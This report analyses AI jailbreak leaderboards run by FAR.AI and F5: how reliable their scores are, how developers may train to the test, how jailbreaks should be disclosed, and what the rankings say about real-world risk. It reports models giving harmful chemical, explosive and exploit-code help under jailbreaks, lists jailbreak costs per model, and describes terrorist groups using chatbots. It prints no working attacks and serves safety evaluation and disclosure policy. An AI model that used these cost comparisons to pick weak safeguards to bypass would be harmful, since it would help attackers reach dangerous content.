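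The two boards may disagree because they test different subjects. OpenAI may have concentrated its strongest filters on the domains that FAR.AI tests and relied more on the model's own refusals elsewhere. If so, both boards could be right. FAR.AI's result is more relevant to a company worried about chemical weapons, and F5's is more relevant to one worried about customers manipulating its chatbot.

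F5 Labs also cites an outside check as a reason to trust its ranking. Researchers had tried a new type of attack on 26 models, and those that resisted it best were also at the top of F5's leaderboard. The check is useful, but F5 can't repeat it with the same attack because it added that attack to its own test in July.

### How a leaderboard goes out of date

New models arrive faster than most boards can test them thoroughly. F5 scored twelve models for the first time in July and sixteen more in August. None of the seven systems that FAR.AI tested in June and July appears in the late-2026 top ten, which includes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7. FAR.AI's July figures do not apply to GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or any other model that came later.

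An old score can also mislead readers about a model that is still on sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department restricted access to it after Amazon researchers got the model to write code for exploiting a software flaw. Anthropic suspended the model for 18 days, then brought it back under the same name with a retrained filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of tests. F5's score of 98.01 and FAR.AI's result from mid-July both apply to the revised system. A score from 10 June would have measured a different set of safeguards.

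Frequent testing helps, but it also produces false alarms. RiskRubric, a board described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025), scores every model daily. If a board tracked 55 models, as F5 did in July, and reported every change outside a 95% margin, it would report about three changes per round even if no model had changed (own arithmetic). A daily board should wait until a change persists for several rounds before it changes a model's rank.

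Each edition could include two controls to separate changes in the system from changes in the test. One is an anchor set, a group of attacks that stays the same across editions. The other is a few open-weight models that the testers run on their own computers with fixed settings. These models cannot change, so any large shift in their scores must come from the test. If F5 had published such a control in August, readers would know how to interpret Grok 4.3's 54 points.

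The leaderboard should also label each score with the model version, date and settings, the edition of the attack set, the version of the judge, and any safeguard change the developer has announced since the previous test. If the testers change the attacks or the scoring, they should score some older systems using both the old and new methods and publish both results, so that readers can compare scores from before and after the change.

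### Training to the test

Once a leaderboard matters to customers and regulators, developers have a reason to optimize for the score itself. A developer could train its filters on the published kinds of attack and reach the top without making its models much safer against other kinds.

FAR.AI partly wants this to happen. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same method to generate millions of attacks to improve their safeguards. This makes sense for a minimum standard, since a system that blocks every known combination of public techniques is better than one that doesn't. But the improved score could mislead readers who take it as a sign of general strength.

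Safeguards can perform much worse on new attacks than on public benchmarks. F5's *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails* describes a study of guard models, which are filters that detect harmful prompts. One of the best, Qwen3Guard-8B, detected about 91% of attacks on public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new attacks. An IBM filter's accuracy fell much less, but it was only 56% on the public benchmarks. F5's own researchers found that general-purpose models also resisted public collections of attacks much better than new variations on them.

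Withholding some attacks is the most direct defence, and FAR.AI says it deliberately did so. If a system does well on the public attacks and badly on the withheld ones, its developer has probably trained for the test. The withheld set need not be large. Suppose Google fixed Gemini against every published variant, but it stayed as weak as before against new ones. Two hundred new random variants would have a 97% chance of including at least one universal jailbreak, and ten new variants from the expert would almost certainly include one (own arithmetic). The new variants would have to use building blocks that Google had never seen, because new combinations of the old blocks would test the same repairs again.

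Another option is to replace the attacks regularly, as F5 and CalypsoAI have both done. This leaves developers less to train on, but it makes editions hard to compare, as Grok 4.3's scores show. A leaderboard can combine the two approaches by keeping an anchor set of fixed attacks for comparison over time and ranking systems on the new ones.

Private trials need limits because a developer that can test several candidate versions and publish only the best result will raise its score through luck alone. Suppose it submits ten equally secure versions to a board like F5's, and chance moves each score by about two points either way (a standard deviation of 2). The best of the ten will score about three points too high on average. Three extra points would have lifted Claude Sonnet 5.5 from ninth to second place in F5's late-2026 table (own arithmetic). A board can prevent this by allowing each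 developer the same small number of trials, publishing how many each one used, and running a new official test on the version that customers get.

### Whether FAR.AI's earlier work favoured the leaders

Pre-release testing is also a kind of private trial, and FAR.AI had done it for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that later ranked highest. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, reports that the team found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with the two companies to reduce them. The team bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the flaw before launch.

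Both companies therefore had about a year to strengthen their safeguards against the team's favourite methods, while SpaceXAI and Google might have faced some of those methods for the first time.

Greater investment is a simpler explanation than exposure to FAR.AI's methods, and several facts favour it. FAR.AI took most of its building blocks from public sources, which every developer could study. Exposure also does not explain why Gemini and Grok 4.5 resisted attacks well in biology but poorly elsewhere, because FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 variants in every domain. F5 used different attacks and also ranked Anthropic first, though its results do not support OpenAI's tie with Anthropic.

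The UK's AI Security Institute has similar evidence. According to the summary of Davies's talk, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and the gains came from engineering effort. Davies's team had worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its filters, to find attacks and fix the weaknesses they exposed, so the leaders learned from more than one outside team.

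The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because inviting outsiders to attack a system is one way of investing in it. Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers usually need about a year of work, with feedback from third parties, before their safeguards are reasonably robust. A developer deserves a better score for repairing the weakness behind a reported attack, which improves safety much more than learning to recognise a particular team's style.

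Google's case adds a little evidence. In 2025, FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic how readily their models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made such attempts much less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro still did badly on the leaderboard, so contact with FAR.AI was evidently not enough for a good result. However, the 2025 project used no jailbreaks, so Google learned little from it about resisting them.

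Investment probably accounts for most of the gap between the two pairs of developers, though prior exposure may have widened it somewhat. To test the effect of exposure, FAR.AI could ask an expert from another organisation, who has never worked for any of the four companies, to compose a few hundred variants from their own building blocks. If the expert still found no universal jailbreaks for Claude and GPT models, exposure would be a poor explanation for the gap.

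### Funding and contracts

An evaluator may also have reasons to favour a company that it depends on for fees, early access to models or future projects. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard independent, and its 2025 newsletter names Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and UK AISI among its funders, none of which develops a ranked model. However, a donor may itself have invested in an AI company, so a list of donors is not enough to establish independence.

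It is unclear from the newsletter whether OpenAI or Anthropic paid for the work on GPT-5 and Opus 4. Payment would not make the July results wrong, and a fixed list of attacks gives an evaluator little opportunity to favour a company once the test has begun. The evaluator has more opportunity beforehand, especially when choosing which domains and techniques to include. Readers could better judge the risk of favouritism if FAR.AI listed every engagement with a ranked company, including its dates, who paid, and whether the company could restrict what FAR.AI published.

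F5 has a more obvious commercial interest because it sells AI Guardrails, which protects companies' AI systems, and AI Red Team, which attacks them. It states that this work directly informs its leaderboards. Low scores help advertise both products, so F5 has a reason to make models in general look vulnerable, but no clear reason to put Anthropic above xAI. Its ranking is therefore easier to trust than its absolute scores. The same disclosures would be useful here, particularly whether any ranked developer is an F5 customer.

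## Telling developers before publication

Testing models for a leaderboard produces working attacks as well as a ranking. FAR.AI's press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the July tests found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both available to customers at the time. Criminals could copy these attacks if the testers published them, but if the testers said nothing, the companies might leave the weaknesses unfixed and customers would not know about them.

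People who find flaws in ordinary software face the same problem. They usually tell the affected developer about a flaw and allow time to fix it before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

### How coordinated disclosure works for software

The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software. They agree on a deadline, the company prepares a fix, and the finder publishes the details once users can install the fix. If the company misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway, which gives the company a reason to hurry.

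When several companies' products share a flaw, a neutral coordinator can inform all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the arrangement as a hard-won compromise between researchers and companies. The finder typically did not publish for a few months but could tell other affected parties privately, and no single company could suppress the finding forever.

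Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt similar rules. Both have a personal interest in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to fix

A software flaw is usually in an identifiable piece of code, and once the company has corrected it, the finder can confirm the fix by repeating the attack. With a jailbreak, however, a developer can train a filter to recognise the reported wording without fixing the underlying weakness. Timm and colleagues relied on this when they reworded public prompts for their attacks. A developer who tests a fix only against the original prompt may therefore mistake a superficial fix for a complete one.

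After a developer fixes a jailbreak, testers can try new versions of it, but they can't try them all. If they try 30 and all fail, up to about 10% of such versions could still work, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts, all failing (own arithmetic, using the rule of three). Testers should therefore report how many versions they tried instead of just calling the jailbreak fixed. Sometimes testers can't check the final fix, as happened to AISI with GPT-5.5.

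A jailbreak may work on several developers' models. All of those developers need the report, but they will probably not finish their repairs on the same day. If the first to finish announces its fix, attackers learn there is something worth trying on the other developers' models.

The developer of a hosted model may need less time than a software company, because it can change a filter on its own computers and protect every customer at once. Users of ordinary software have to install updates, and Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he had heard of hospitals taking more than a year to update their operating systems. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

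### What FAR.AI shared, and when

Before publication, FAR.AI sent an unredacted report to every company it had evaluated, so that they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards. It also sent unredacted transcripts to the companies whose systems had failed.

The public version leaves out details that could help someone carry out an attack. It includes one shortened conversation each from Gemini and Grok, but not the jailbreaks that produced them. It also includes a chart of how much individual building blocks help an attacker, with some identified only by number. Governments, established researchers and other readers FAR.AI accepts can request the full version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

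The public report doesn't include the date on which the companies received their reports. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and published on 29 July, at most 16 days after testing began (own arithmetic). The developers of these three models must have had less notice than that, because FAR.AI first had to run the attacks and write up the results. If FAR.AI had sent its report on Monday 20 July, SpaceXAI would have had nine days to deal with the Grok 4.5 findings. Google may have had more notice, since testing of Gemini 3.1 Pro began 30 days before publication (own arithmetic).

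Sixteen days is enough to check facts and block some of the reported attacks, but not to build strong safeguards, which Gleave says usually takes about a year. Anthropic needed 18 days to retrain a filter against one reported technique and restore Claude Fable 5, even in an emergency with the model withdrawn from sale, whereas SpaceXAI had to deal with hundreds of jailbreaks across four domains.

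But a longer deadline would also have had drawbacks. FAR.AI tested four systems in the week of 29 June, and the tests two weeks later included newer counterparts of three of them. If publication were delayed three months for repairs, the leaderboard might show scores for models that few people still used.

Short notice is also less dangerous when the testers withhold the attacks. A criminal who reads the public report learns that Grok is a better target than Claude, but doesn't get a working jailbreak. Most of the building blocks were already public, and a random search with FAR.AI's tools cost under $300, so a capable attacker probably did not need the leaderboard. FAR.AI's timetable was defensible for these attacks, but it would be much harder to defend for a new method that nobody else was likely to find soon.

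Because all four companies received the full findings, Anthropic and OpenAI could study attacks that had worked on their competitors. This helps them check their own systems, but it also gives more people working attacks on systems that are still vulnerable. A leaderboard's operators could reduce this risk by sending every developer the list of attacks but only its own results until the other developers have fixed their systems.

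### How the developers responded

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results should not be treated as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google uses several layers of protection and is constantly improving them. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesperson, said the findings reflected the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

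Shah is right that FAR.AI counts all universal jailbreaks equally, even though some may give an attacker much more useful help than others. But this only partly answers the finding of 249 universal jailbreaks. Google's filters were also running during the test, so most of the layers Shah mentions had a chance to stop the attacks. (Slower reviews of customer accounts were an exception.)

Neither company's statement identifies a specific repair, and FAR.AI's public report gives no results from after a fix, so outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the July attacks still work. Gray Swan's November 2026 results don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was repaired either, because they come from different attacks on newer models. Gray Swan reported that a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the chemical safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2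 Astra.

In 2025, FAR.AI told three companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about harmful persuasion by their models. All three later released models that attempted it much less often, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. The reports may have helped, but the newer models might have improved without them.

### Publishing results without names

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reduces the risk to developers by replacing the names of the 39 text systems it covers with labels such as "De-Identified System 1". MLCommons gave each system two grades on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, one for its answers to plain harmful requests and one for its answers under attack.

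Under attack, 29 systems dropped one grade, six dropped two, and the other four kept their grade. Three systems earned Very Good, the second-highest grade, before the attacks, but none did better than Good under attack. In its announcement, MLCommons reported that the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points.

These results show that attacks weaken most systems, which helps a government decide whether jailbreaks are a general problem. They are much less useful to a hospital choosing a supplier, because it can't tell whether a particular system kept its grade or dropped two grades. Anonymity also protects the developer of the worst system from questions from customers and journalists.

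Withholding names is reasonable while a test is still new. If its automated judge makes serious mistakes, publishing names could damage a company that did nothing wrong. MLCommons describes version 0.5 as a draft meant mainly to validate its method. It scheduled version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026 and planned to include a more accurate judge, public leaderboards and an improved framework for coordinated disclosure.

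A board could also combine the two approaches by publishing the overall results without names, privately giving each developer its own result, and adding the names on a fixed date. Developers would then have time to find mistakes and make repairs, but could not count on staying anonymous.

### Public pressure or quiet cooperation

Developers do not always respond to private reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Nine months later, FAR.AI found universal chemical jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. The company may have fixed Barton-Cooper's particular jailbreak without telling him, but it had not solved the wider problem.

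Some evidence suggests that outside pressure works better. After the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a reported cyber jailbreak, Anthropic opened a programme through which anyone can report such jailbreaks. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks remains much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects pressure on the company rather than the severity of the risks. This is plausible, but they infer it from a single case. iAfrica reports that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes public scores will start a "race to the top".

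A company that expects publicity to embarrass it may stop giving testers early access to its models, and FAR.AI needs that access for its pre-release work. But quiet cooperation has not given FAR.AI much control. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers listen to the organisation but dispute the severity of its findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. A fixed publication date at least gives the testers some bargaining power.

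Pressure can also hurt ordinary users. A developer working to a short deadline may add a crude filter that blocks chemists and security researchers. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 cut off all of the model's users.

Secrecy also puts users at risk, because an attacker may already know about the jailbreak. Gleave compares universal jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker has a fix. An attacker who uses one on a large scale will probably get noticed, but sparing use may go undetected for a long time. Customers who don't know about the weakness cannot add protections or switch to another system.

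On balance, a leaderboard should name the systems and set a deadline, but keep working attacks out of the public report. Most of the pressure on companies comes from their scores, so withholding the attacks, which are the part most useful to criminals, would remove little of that pressure.

### Where testers can report a jailbreak

Many developers have bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but most of these programmes exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe these routes as of August 2026:

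| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug bounty for CBRN jailbreaks | The company must accept the applicant, who signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering all prompts, answers and findings |
| Anthropic | Bug bounty for CBRN jailbreaks | The company must accept the applicant, who signs an NDA and needs consent to disclose even repaired flaws |
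| Anthropic | Unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone without an NDA; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other developers |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | No means of describing the method and no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | The company's bug bounty excludes problems with the model's behaviour |

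Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme.

An organisation running a leaderboard can't safely use the two CBRN bounties, because after signing the NDA it might need a company's permission to publish that company's score. The NDAs also leave it unclear whether a tester may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. FAR.AI can contact people it knows at the companies, but a new organisation may not know anyone there.

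The NDAs may also drive away capable researchers. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent and could not appeal if the company rejected their report. One said the work was in their area of interest but signing an NDA was too much to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence about researchers in general, but the objection is reasonable, particularly since the company also decides how severe each finding is.

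Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time. These terms would let a leaderboard publish its scores.

Some companies may prefer not to acknowledge reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of a model's risks could later help people sue the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of such lawsuits explains some of the silence. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, before retreating from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI worried about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

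### The testers' legal position

Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks most developers' usage policies, even if the tester wants to improve safety. A developer could close the tester's account or threaten legal action. In ordinary security research, companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because many companies exclude them from the programmes the promises apply to.

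This affects which companies a leaderboard can compare. A small university group that tried to send as many harmful requests as FAR.AI did might lose its accounts halfway through, or decide that the legal risk was too great. If one developer gave permission and another threatened to sue, the group might test only the first, and the second would avoid a bad score.

Testers could ask each developer for permission beforehand, but that would alert the developer to the test. The developer might then exempt the account from normal enforcement or watch it unusually closely, and either would make the result less representative of what a real attacker faces. A public safe harbour for anyone who follows stated rules would avoid this problem. The rules could require testers to report what they find, keep dangerous answers secure, and stay away from other people's accounts and data.

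### Shared reporting systems

A jailbreak that affects several companies would be easier to handle if they all used the same reporting system. In July 2026, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged an agreement under which its member companies share information about such weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as members, but not SpaceXAI. If SpaceXAI is outside the agreement, information about a jailbreak that worked on both Gemini and Grok might reach Google through it but not SpaceXAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether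 it leads to fixes.

They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade their severity, inform all affected companies at once, and publish how long each company took to fix its models. A leaderboard could then submit its findings to one organisation with common rules. However, the clearinghouse would need very strong security because it would hold an unusually dangerous collection of working attacks.

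### What to decide before testing

Testers should settle the disclosure rules before they know which developers did badly, so that nobody can accuse them of favouring a company. The deadline could be 45 days for hosted models, with a short extension for a developer that can show real progress. A developer that doesn't reply should not get an extension, because otherwise it could delay publication by ignoring the report.

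The ranking should use scores measured before developers make any fixes, because later scores could reward a developer just for blocking the reported attacks. A later score would still show how the developer responded, so the leaderboard could include one in a separate column, measured with new versions of the attacks.

When an attack works on several systems, the testers should tell all affected developers on the same day. They should also check other major systems, because models that weren't in the first test may have the same weakness.

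The leaderboard should show disputes beside the score. If Google thinks FAR.AI's jailbreaks are not severe, readers should see that objection, FAR.AI's reply and any correction. For serious disagreements, an outside specialist could examine a sample of the answers, which would be fairer than giving either the tester or the developer the final word.

Governments need enough information to recognise a serious danger, but not always the attack itself. A board could tell them which systems are affected and how severe the problem is, and give the full prompts only to a technical body such as an AI safety institute. FAR.AI currently provides its full report to governments on request, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to notify governments and developers at the same time. Automatic notification is better for the most dangerous findings, because a government can't request a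 report that it doesn't know exists. However, notifying governments carries a risk that they will restrict the whole model, as the Fable 5 case shows.

New state laws may make disclosure records more useful. California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety reports, and an Illinois law will soon require outside audits. An auditor could compare a company's safety claims with the jailbreaks testers have reported to it and how long the company took to fix them.

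### A sample calendar

In this invented calendar, testers find one cyber jailbreak that works on systems from three developers, A, B and C. They set a 45-day deadline, with a possible 14-day extension.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The testers confirm that the jailbreak is universal on all three systems and record the scores. |
| 1 | They send the method to all three developers, with each developer's own transcripts, and a summary to a government institute. |
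| 4 | A and B have replied. C has not, so the testers try another contact and ask CERT/CC for help. |
| 10 | A blocks the original wording, but 12 of 30 new versions still work. The testers record the flaw as partly fixed. |
| 15 | B says that the answers are not severe enough to count. The testers ask an outside specialist to examine a sample. |
| 24 | A retrains its filter. Another 30 new versions all fail, and the system refuses no more legitimate test questions than before. |
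| 38 | The specialist agrees with the testers. B shows them an unfinished repair and asks for more time. |
| 45 | The board publishes the original scores, the state of each repair and B's objection, but not the method. |
| 59 | B's repair passes the same test as A's. C has still not replied. |

A agrees not to announce its repair on day 24, because that could prompt attackers to try the same weakness on B and C. B's extension applies only to sharing the method with vetted researchers, so it doesn't delay the scores. From day 45, C's customers know about the weakness and can add their own protections or switch to another system.

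Even after day 59, the testers should not publish the method, because C's system is still vulnerable. They can publish the repair times, which are 23 days for A, 58 for B and more than 58 for C, counted from the day they sent the report. If the testers had published the method on day 16, A would have blocked only the original wording, and B would still have been disputing whether there was anything to fix.

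## What a rank says about real-world risk

A developer that fixes every reported jailbreak makes its own system harder to misuse. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on who wanted the harmful help, where else they could get it, and how much work remained once they had it. A safeguard leaderboard measures one step in the process from seeking help to causing harm, and parts of two others.

### From a jailbreak to harm

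A jailbreak leads to harm only if all of these things happen:

| Link | What has to happen | What FAR.AI's board measures |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Someone wants to do serious harm and thinks a model could help | Nothing |
| Access | That person can reach the model and keep an account | Nothing, because the testers already had access |
| Jailbreak | An attack gets past the filters and the model's refusals | This directly, for fixed attacks |
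| Detection | The developer does not notice and step in | Filters that act at once, but not later account reviews |
| Accurate help | The answer is correct as well as specific | Whether the answer is specific and relevant |
| Uplift | The answer helps more than a textbook, a search engine or another model would | Nothing |
| Practical steps | The person gets the materials, does the work and avoids arrest | Nothing |

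FAR.AI acknowledges most of this. In its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, it warns that the test does not show how useful the answers would be to a real attacker.

A simple formula shows why the missing links matter:

Extra attacks = N × J × (p₁ − p₀)

A leaderboard provides evidence only about J, the share of people trying to use the model for an attack who get accurate help without being stopped. It provides no evidence about N, the number of people who try, or about the uplift, which is the difference between a person's chance of then succeeding with the model's help (p₁) and without it (p₀).

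Suppose one system helps 40% of the people who try to misuse it and raises the chance of a successful attack by 0.1 percentage points for each person it helps. A better-defended but more capable system helps only 4%, but raises their chances by 1 percentage point. If the same number of people try to misuse each system, both cause the same number of extra attacks (own arithmetic), although a leaderboard would rank the second far higher.

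### Terrorists who already use chatbots

Some terrorist groups already have both the motive to misuse frontier models and access to them. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, which include products from all four developers on FAR.AI's board. ISIS had reportedly offered training in jailbreaking since 2023, and both of Boko Haram's factions set up AI units.

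Some of the help fell within FAR.AI's domains, notably the design of explosive devices, but much of it did not. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the factions used AI at every stage of military activity, from preparing missions to reviewing them afterwards. A former member quoted in Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* recalled learning from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle. According to ADF Magazine, commanders also asked how to get past the trenches around military bases. A system could refuse all 72 of FAR.AI's explosives requests and still answer questions like these, because an engineer or a historian might ask them too.

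The study is good evidence that organised attackers try several models and get past some safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of uplift, because it relies on former members' recollections of the benefits and nobody can say how the same raids would have gone without AI. The accounts also concern old models, because the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, at least a year and a half before FAR.AI's July tests. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026, but the models the interviewees used are old in either case. The interviewees' experience therefore doesn't show whether the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would have stopped them.

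Juelich wants developers and governments to test models against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back" (quoted in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*). Sharing lowers the cost to jailbreak per person. If 100 members of a group use one jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, the cost is $142 each (own arithmetic).

### Whether security depends on the weakest model

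FAR.AI argues in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others until they give up, attract attention or find a model that complies. The security of all the models together therefore depends greatly on the weakest ones the attacker can reach.

The modelled costs that Timm and colleagues published can illustrate the argument. The median across the five domains is $164 for Grok 4.5, $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for each of the two leaders. The cheapest route to a universal jailbreak changes as follows when developers improve their safeguards (own arithmetic):

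| Improvement | Cheapest route among the four |
|---|---|
| None | $164, through Grok 4.5 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI double the cost of breaking their systems | $164, through Grok 4.5 |
| Google brings Gemini 3.1 Pro up to the leaders' level | $164, through Grok 4.5 |
| SpaceXAI brings Grok 4.5 up to the leaders' level | $393, through Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Google and SpaceXAI both reach the leaders' level | more than $14,200 |

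Even a huge improvement to Grok's safeguards would raise the cost of the cheapest route only 2.4-fold, because attackers could switch to Gemini. The cost rises much more when both companies improve, which is an argument for a standard that applies to all AI companies.

The medians don't show differences between domains. If only SpaceXAI fixed its system, the cost of the cheapest route would triple in the chemical domain, from $102 to $307, but nearly double for explosives, from $164 to $316 (own arithmetic). In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four systems, so an attacker using this method would gain nothing by moving from Claude to Grok. The weakest-model argument therefore has the least support in biology, the domain developers have worked on longest.

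The argument also assumes that attackers know which model is cheapest to jailbreak. Some people may try the chatbot they already use and stop when it refuses. The next table compares people who stay with one of the four models, chosen at random, with people who start with the cheapest one to jailbreak. Everyone has $500 for API fees and searches at random. The percentages are the shares who would find a universal jailbreak, calculated from the median costs with $14,200 as the leaders' cost (own arithmetic).

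| Safeguards | Stay with one model | Know the cheapest model |
|---|---|---|
| Both leaders as weak as Grok 4.5 | 89% | 95% |
| As FAR.AI found them in July 2026 | 44% | 95% |
| Grok 4.5 brought up to the leaders' level | 21% | 72% |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both brought up | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Anthropic and OpenAI's work on safeguards halves the success rate among people who stay with one model, but makes no difference to people who know which model is easiest to misuse. FAR.AI's slogan is true only of the second group. Boko Haram's use of six chatbots suggests that organised groups are in the second group, while an angry teenager may not be. A public ranking probably moves a few people from the first group to the second.

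### Weak models, capable models and open models

An attacker needs a model that is both able and willing to help. Grok's low price would not matter if it could not do the job. But flagship models differ much less in general capability than in safeguards. In July 2026, F5 Labs reported average performance of roughly 38% to 53% for the latest flagships and security scores from 16.25 to 93.08. For many purposes, the easiest model to break will therefore be nearly as useful as the hardest.

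Small differences in ability could still matter for the most difficult tasks. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a state-backed group had used Claude for a cyber-espionage campaign, even though other companies' models had weaker protections. (Anthropic's strongest filters at the time covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not hacking.) For a skilled attacker, a better model may be worth the extra effort of bypassing its safeguards.

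The argument works better when applied to one dangerous task at a time. The relevant model is then the easiest one to jailbreak among those that can do the task. If only Claude Fable 5 could do it, an attacker would have to get past Fable 5's safeguards, however weak Grok's were. A leaderboard could help readers judge this by publishing each system's dangerous capabilities, measured without safeguards, beside its resistance to jailbreaks.

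FAR.AI's board omits open-weight models, which are so easy to break that the true minimum cost may be well below $164. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with weak security, came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability in F5 Labs' July edition. Fixing both Grok and Gemini would do little to stop a determined attacker from using AI for any task that GLM-5.2 can do.

Safeguards on hosted models are still useful. Running a large open model takes expensive hardware or a hosting company willing to provide it, and some people who would misuse one will get neither. Safeguards also matter for abilities that open models do not have yet. If open models took a year to catch up with the best hosted ones, good safeguards would give defenders that year to fix software flaws or prepare medical countermeasures.

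Weak competitors can also make a jailbreak of a strong system seem less serious. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system compares a jailbreak with existing tools, including other models with fewer safeguards, as Tom's Hardware notes. Anthropic had already published an early draft of a similar scale when it brought Fable 5 back, and according to SecurityBrief UK, that draft also makes comparisons with public tools and sources.

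A jailbreak of Claude that unlocked only what Grok already provided could therefore score zero for capability gain, and Anthropic would have less reason to fix it quickly. If SpaceXAI then fixed Grok, the same jailbreak could become more serious without any change to Claude. This is a sensible way to prioritize fixes, but it lets developers justify delay by pointing to a weaker competitor. The Forum partly guards against this by saying that developers should still address zero-scoring jailbreaks under their ordinary policies.

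### Who would be put off by the price

FAR.AI's cost bands run from weak (below $500) to strong (above $5,000). Timm and colleagues don't justify them with a threat model, which is an account of who might attack, what they want and what they can spend. They introduce the bands only in the captions of cost tables, and leave more precise estimates for different kinds of attacker to later work.

A few hundred dollars would deter hardly anyone who was serious. It might deter someone acting on impulse, though the effort of searching would probably put them off first. $14,000 is a real obstacle for many individuals, but not for an armed group with its own AI unit, and it is negligible for a state.

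The effect also depends on what the rest of the plan costs. A $14,200 jailbreak makes an attack that would otherwise cost $2,000 about eight times as expensive, but adds about 7% to the cost of a $200,000 attack (own arithmetic).

Criminals who expect to make money will compare the price of a jailbreak with the return. Suppose a jailbreak raises a ransomware gang's chance of collecting $1 million by five percentage points. It is worth $50,000 to the gang, and safeguards that FAR.AI calls strong would not deter it. The same price might well deter someone planning an explosive attack with no prospect of profit. Bands based on a threat model would therefore differ between domains and account for the attacker's working time and risk of arrest. Until FAR.AI has evidence on what attackers can spend, it would do better to publish the costs without the labels.

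### What AI help was worth to novices in a laboratory

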